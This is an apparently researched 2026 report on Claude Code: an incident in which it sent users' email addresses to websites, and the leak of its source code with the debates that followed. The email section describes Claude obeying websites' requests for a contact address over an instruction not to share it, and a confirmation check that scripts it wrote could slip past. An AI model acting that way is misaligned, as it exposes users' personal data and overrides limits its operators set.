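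*Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Lydia Hallie, who works on Claude Code, explained on Hacker News why the tool had sent email addresses to websites. Users had complained that Claude invented names when it filled in the author of a file, so Anthropic put the email address of the user's account into Claude's context.

Some websites ask automated programs to give a contact address. OpenNET's *Claude Code раскрывал email пользователя при обращении к некоторым сайтам* (2026) mentions Wikipedia and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes companies' financial filings. The address usually goes in the User-Agent header, a line of text with which a program identifies itself to a website. If a developer asked Claude to download a company's annual report, Claude might write a command that began like this:

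```
curl -A "filing-research jane@example.com"
```

The SEC's server would then receive Jane's address and might keep it in its logs. Claude had followed the website's request without anyone asking Jane. Her address was exposed only in commands that Claude wrote itself, because Claude Code's built-in web tools send a fixed header.

Anthropic had tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to the context in August not to send the address to outside services unless the user asked. As with instructions in CLAUDE.md files, Claude did not always follow it, and sometimes followed the website's request instead.

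Lazzaroni traces the warnings back to April 25, when a user reported that Claude Code always added the account's address to the context and asked for a way to turn this off. The report was eventually closed and labelled inactive. In September, a developer found his address in a request to crates.io, a registry of Rust packages. In October, one user found nine such requests to the SEC, all by subagents, and another found 15 in four projects. These users had searched their own session histories, so the number of people affected is unknown.

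Version 2.1.317, released on November 2, added a check that asks the user before a command sends the address. Hallie acknowledged that it misses some cases, such as a script that Claude writes and then runs. The user who complained on November 5 had seen the problem in version 2.1.318, which already had the check. Many other users did not have the check yet, because the slower "stable" release channel was still on version 2.1.311 on November 6. Claessens (2026) reported in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* that Anthropic had apologised. Hallie said that the next release would remove the address from the context altogether, which is the only complete remedy because Claude would then have no address to send.

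Anthropic published the source map by accident, but it put the email address in the context on purpose, and the harm came from how Claude used it. The email problem also exposed customers' personal data, whereas Anthropic had been able to say that the March leak did not. The hidden time-zone and server markers discovered in June differed from both, because Anthropic had intended to collect that information. Anthropic had warning of the source map problem from the 2025 leak and of the email problem from its own users, but each time it did not fix the underlying cause before the problem happened again on a larger scale.

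## What developers, rivals and researchers made of the source

Many programmers first treated the leak as entertainment. According to WeAreDevelopers, early coverage focused on the Buddy companion and the 187 verbs, such as "Ruminating" and "Flibbertigibbeting", that Claude Code displays while it works.

Others searched the source for secrets. On Hacker News, the user treexs thought Anthropic's big loss was its product roadmap, and suggested that readers use their own coding agents to find more in the source. Another user, charcircuit, replied that people had long been running modified copies of Claude Code with feature flags forced on. Forcing flags on could not have enabled KAIROS, because its code was missing from the public bundle.

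In the same discussion, foob noticed that Anthropic had at first only marked the faulty version as deprecated, with the message "Unpublished". Deprecating a version warns people against using it but leaves it available for download. foob joked that it looked as if somebody had asked Claude to unpublish the package. Another explanation is that npm restricts the removal of packages that others depend on. One user counted at least 231 packages that depended on Claude Code, so Anthropic probably had to ask npm's staff to remove the version.

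Some readers used the source for practical purposes. According to AkitaOnRails, a user called iamfakeguru learned from it that Claude Code reads at most 2,000 lines of a file at a time and drops the rest without warning. iamfakeguru then published a CLAUDE.md file with ten rules, which tell Claude to read long files in pieces, reread a file before editing it, and run checks before declaring success. Another developer released free-code, a modified copy with the telemetry removed and 54 experimental features turned on.

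Sigrid Jin, who made claw-code, called the aftermath "a massive sharing party", according to Futurism. He hoped it would give more people access to coding agents, and mentioned cardiologists who were building apps for their patients. But the cardiologists were already using coding agents, and the source code of several agents was public before the leak.

### The dispute over code quality

Many programmers were unimpressed by how the code was organised, which the bundle had hidden and the source map revealed. In the discussion with treexs, the user mohsen1 singled out `print.ts`, a file of 5,594 lines. One function, which runs Claude Code without its terminal interface, took up 3,167 of those lines. mohsen1 counted about 486 points where the function could branch, with conditions and loops nested up to 12 deep. It ran the agent loop, handled rate limits, logged in to Amazon's cloud and installed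 plugins, among other jobs. mohsen1 thought it should have been split into at least eight to ten modules.

Long functions are risky to change. An engineer who adjusts how the program responds to a rate limit has to avoid disturbing plugin installation, which happens in the same function. Tests are also harder to write, because a test can't easily run one of these jobs without the others.

Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* blamed a culture of careless AI-written code. It cited Anthropic's statements that Claude wrote all of Claude Code, and concluded that the company could not build a good product with its own tools. It also quoted Boris Cherny's response to the leak, recommending "finding ways to go faster, rather than introducing more process", with more automation and Claude checking the results.

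Several details in the Tech Trenches article are wrong or doubtful. It accuses Anthropic of documenting the compaction bug that wasted 250,000 calls a day and shipping it anyway. The leaked version already had the fix, so the code comment about the bug more likely explains why an engineer added it. The article also lists three other files as 46,000, 29,000 and 25,000 lines long, which together exceed its own count of 64,464 lines of core code. Those numbers are probably file sizes in bytes. Finally, it presents the idea that reviewing AI-written code is pointless as the team's philosophy. The idea came from a Hacker News user, apparently an outsider, and the article omits the user's qualifier, "as far as i've been lead to understand".

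The criticism of the function itself is still fair, since 3,167 lines are hard to maintain whoever wrote them. Without the program's change history, readers can't tell whether Claude or a person wrote the function, or how much of it anyone reviewed. Neither Tech Trenches nor AkitaOnRails compared it with the longest functions in Codex or Gemini CLI, whose code is public.

On Hacker News, phtrivier suggested that if only models write, read and edit a program, good tests matter more than readability. Another user, olmo23, argued that splitting up the code could be counterproductive because of how an agent's tool calls work. But Claude Code limits each read to 2,000 lines, so Claude would need three calls to read `print.ts` and at least two for the long function alone. With smaller modules, it could read only the part it needed.

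A developer called thekitze asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate the code. It gave the code 6.5 out of 10, calling it "staff-engineer spaghetti" (tangled code by a senior programmer) but also "performance-aware" and "surgically optimized". AkitaOnRails took this to mean that the team had been under pressure to ship quickly and had not cleaned up afterwards.

A different model or prompt might have produced a different score, so the score is not a measurement. The description does fit parts of the program, such as its careful reuse of cached text. But the long function is more plausibly the result of haste. Performance can't explain it, because a bundler merges the source files anyway, so dividing them up would barely slow the program.

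*The Claude Code Leak* (Fabisevich, 2026) agreed that the code was "kind of garbage" but took Claude Code's commercial success as evidence that even programmers care more about results than about code. Fabisevich argued that a company can move much faster if it monitors the effects of every change and quickly reverses the bad ones.

The compaction bug partly supports him, because Anthropic had measured the failures across all users and needed only a small fix. It also shows the drawback of finding faults this way, since many sessions had already failed repeatedly.

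Claude Code's behavior is better evidence of its quality than the length of a function. Tech Trenches cites a user's report that one Claude Code process used 36.5 GB of memory on a machine with 18 GB, and an estimate that bots had closed between 49% and 71% of the 26,792 closed issue reports. The memory report doesn't show how common the problem was, but it describes a problem that affected a customer and could be noticed without the source code.

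### Estimates of the damage

Fortune (2026) judged the source leak potentially more damaging than the exposure of the Mythos draft. Axios wrote that it gave competitors a detailed roadmap of unreleased features. Futurism cited the Wall Street Journal's view that rivals would find it easier to reverse engineer Claude Code and might catch up quickly. Anthropic had stressed that the leak did not include Claude's weights. TechCentral.ie called this "technically true, and slightly beside the point", because much of the value now lay in the harness.

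Security specialists were calmer. Paul Price, founder of Code Wall, told Business Insider that the leak was "more embarrassing than detrimental", as quoted by Live in the Future. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told IT Brew (2026) that it could be seen as more of a "goof" than a disaster.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Price considered what kind of material had leaked. The higher estimates concern engineering methods and plans, which can help a competitor without putting customers at risk.

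The value of those methods depends on how much a harness adds to a model. Raschka, writing about coding agents in general, suspects that one of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could match Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code if it ran in a similar harness. If he is right, the makers of open-weight models had the most to gain from the leak. He calls his comparison speculative and adds that models usually benefit from extra training for a particular harness, which the source code could not supply.

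Lin and colleagues, in an experiment summarised by Barbaste and colleagues, measured how much different parts of a harness affect an agent's performance. They started with an agent that could only run shell commands and had software improve its harness until the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, better tools 3.3, and middleware (code that applies rules between steps) 2.2. The new system prompt, used alone, lowered the score by 2.3 points. A rival that copied only Anthropic's prompts might therefore have gained little, though the experiment did not involve Claude Code's own harness.

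eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* reads the companies' choices as evidence of what they value. OpenAI publishes its harness, so it must expect its advantage to come from elsewhere, such as its models and distribution. Anthropic kept its harness closed, which implies that it considered the harness valuable. This is good evidence of what Anthropic believed, but the belief could have been mistaken.

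Barbaste and colleagues report that Google announced a closed-source successor to Gemini CLI, called Antigravity CLI, in May and ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers on June 18. So at least one major rival seems to have decided, after the leak, that a harness was worth keeping private.

Fabisevich thought Anthropic could make Claude Code open source tomorrow without changing anything, because customers pay for a model and a harness that work well together. He pointed out that Codex and Gemini CLI were already open source and neither had become as prominent among developers. This shows that publishing a harness doesn't guarantee success, but it is weaker evidence about what a competitor could learn from a successful product's code.

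Claude Code's sales after March would not settle the argument either. Even a clear rise or fall would be hard to attribute to the leak, because new models, subscription changes and the restrictions on third-party tools could all have affected sales in the same months.

### What rivals had adopted by July 2026

The most direct evidence comes from the rivals' own code. Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July versions of the harnesses and concluded that developers had gone from arriving at similar designs independently to imitating one another. The researchers describe Claude Code as "the reference others copy".

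Codex adopted the names of Claude Code's hook events word for word. It also gained an importer that finds saved Claude Code sessions on a user's computer and converts them to Codex's format, so a developer could continue a Claude Code conversation in Codex. The importer also offers to translate the user's settings. OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format, and OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folders.

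Most of this did not require the leaked source.

| What the rival adopted | Where its developers could have found it |
|---|---|
| Codex: hook event names | Settings files that Claude Code users write |
| Codex: importing sessions and settings | Files saved on each user's computer |
| OpenHands: plugin format | Plugins that other developers publish |
| OpenCode: skills written for Claude Code | Skills folders on users' computers |
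| OpenHands: a boundary between the fixed and changing parts of the prompt | Possibly recorded requests, but less easily |

The first four are points where users or other programs interact with Claude Code. A team that wants to check every command before it runs has to type `PreToolUse` into a settings file, so Anthropic had to tell users that name. Likewise, nobody could write a plugin without knowing the format.

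If a rival learned anything from the leak, it was most likely the prompt boundary, since users never have to deal with it. But Anthropic's prices already gave every developer a reason to put stable text first, and Barbaste and colleagues do not report where the OpenHands team got the idea.

The study also can't show whether rivals copied Claude Code any faster after the leak than before, because its earlier snapshots date from April, after the leak. Changes in the sample also exaggerate how quickly some ideas spread. The number of harnesses that let users restore their files to an earlier point in a session rose from one to three, but the two additions, OpenCode and Hermes, were not in the April edition. The number that load tool descriptions only when needed also rose from one to three. The additions were Hermes and Codex, and Barbaste and colleagues think Codex arrived at the idea independently.

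Developers were also copying from programs with published source code. Comments in Hermes' code credit OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose for particular features. In China, Alibaba built its Qwen Code agent from a fork of Gemini CLI, which Google's licence allowed. A Chinese company that wanted a tested harness could start from code like that with much less legal risk than from the leaked files.

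Similar features can also arise without copying. In the Hacker News discussion, TIPSIO said they had released a personal agent a month earlier with scheduled jobs and an animated dog drawn in text characters. The dog resembled Buddy, which was not yet public.

Rivals had a commercial reason to make these changes even without the leak. A customer who has written dozens of hooks and skills for Claude Code is more likely to switch to a program that accepts them. Anthropic's engineers also discuss their methods openly. At a conference in July, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team about tool design, testing and the security of coding agents.

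On this evidence, the lower estimates of competitive damage look more accurate. The study found a lot of imitation, mainly of things Claude Code's users could already see. It could easily have missed subtler borrowing, such as an engineer at another company avoiding a mistake after reading the leaked compaction code.

### Research on the leaked code

Researchers benefited more clearly than rivals did. Liu and colleagues say they studied the source because Anthropic publishes instructions for users but no detailed description of Claude Code's architecture. In a footnote, they state that all their material came from publicly available sources, that none of it was "private, confidential, or unauthorized", and that Anthropic owns the rights to the code.

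The word "unauthorized" is hard to defend. Anthropic had published the file by mistake and had asked GitHub to remove copies two weeks before the paper appeared. Being able to download a file does not give someone permission to use it. The researchers could have made the better argument that copyright does not stop anyone from describing how a program works. They mostly described the design in their own words and named the relevant files, without republishing the code.

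Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, gave a more careful justification. They acknowledged Anthropic's ownership, stated an educational purpose and noted that they did not host or distribute the source. They searched the code for other companies' product names and found more than 120 companies. One list contains 489 names of outside tools whose results Claude Code summarizes on the screen, whereas results from unlisted tools appear in full. Another has 89 entries for websites, mostly software documentation, that Claude can read without the user supplying an address.

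Ong and Vikati say that none of this changes which tools Claude recommends. They suggest that developers are more likely to disconnect a tool that clutters the screen, but offer no data for this. The program checks only a tool's name, not which company's server provides it, so a newcomer could apparently get the shorter display by reusing a listed name.

Other researchers avoided the leaked code. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold*, a study from about the same time, examined 13 open-source coding agents. It excluded Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the agent's source code, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Readers can download the exact versions Rombaut used and check the findings, but the study omits one of the most widely used agents.

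Barbaste and colleagues suggest that readers check their claims about Claude Code against its public software development kit and the current program's behaviour. By July the program had reached version 2.1.206, 118 version numbers after the leaked one. From their two editions, the researchers concluded that counts of tools and features go out of date within weeks, while descriptions of a harness's basic structure had so far stayed accurate.
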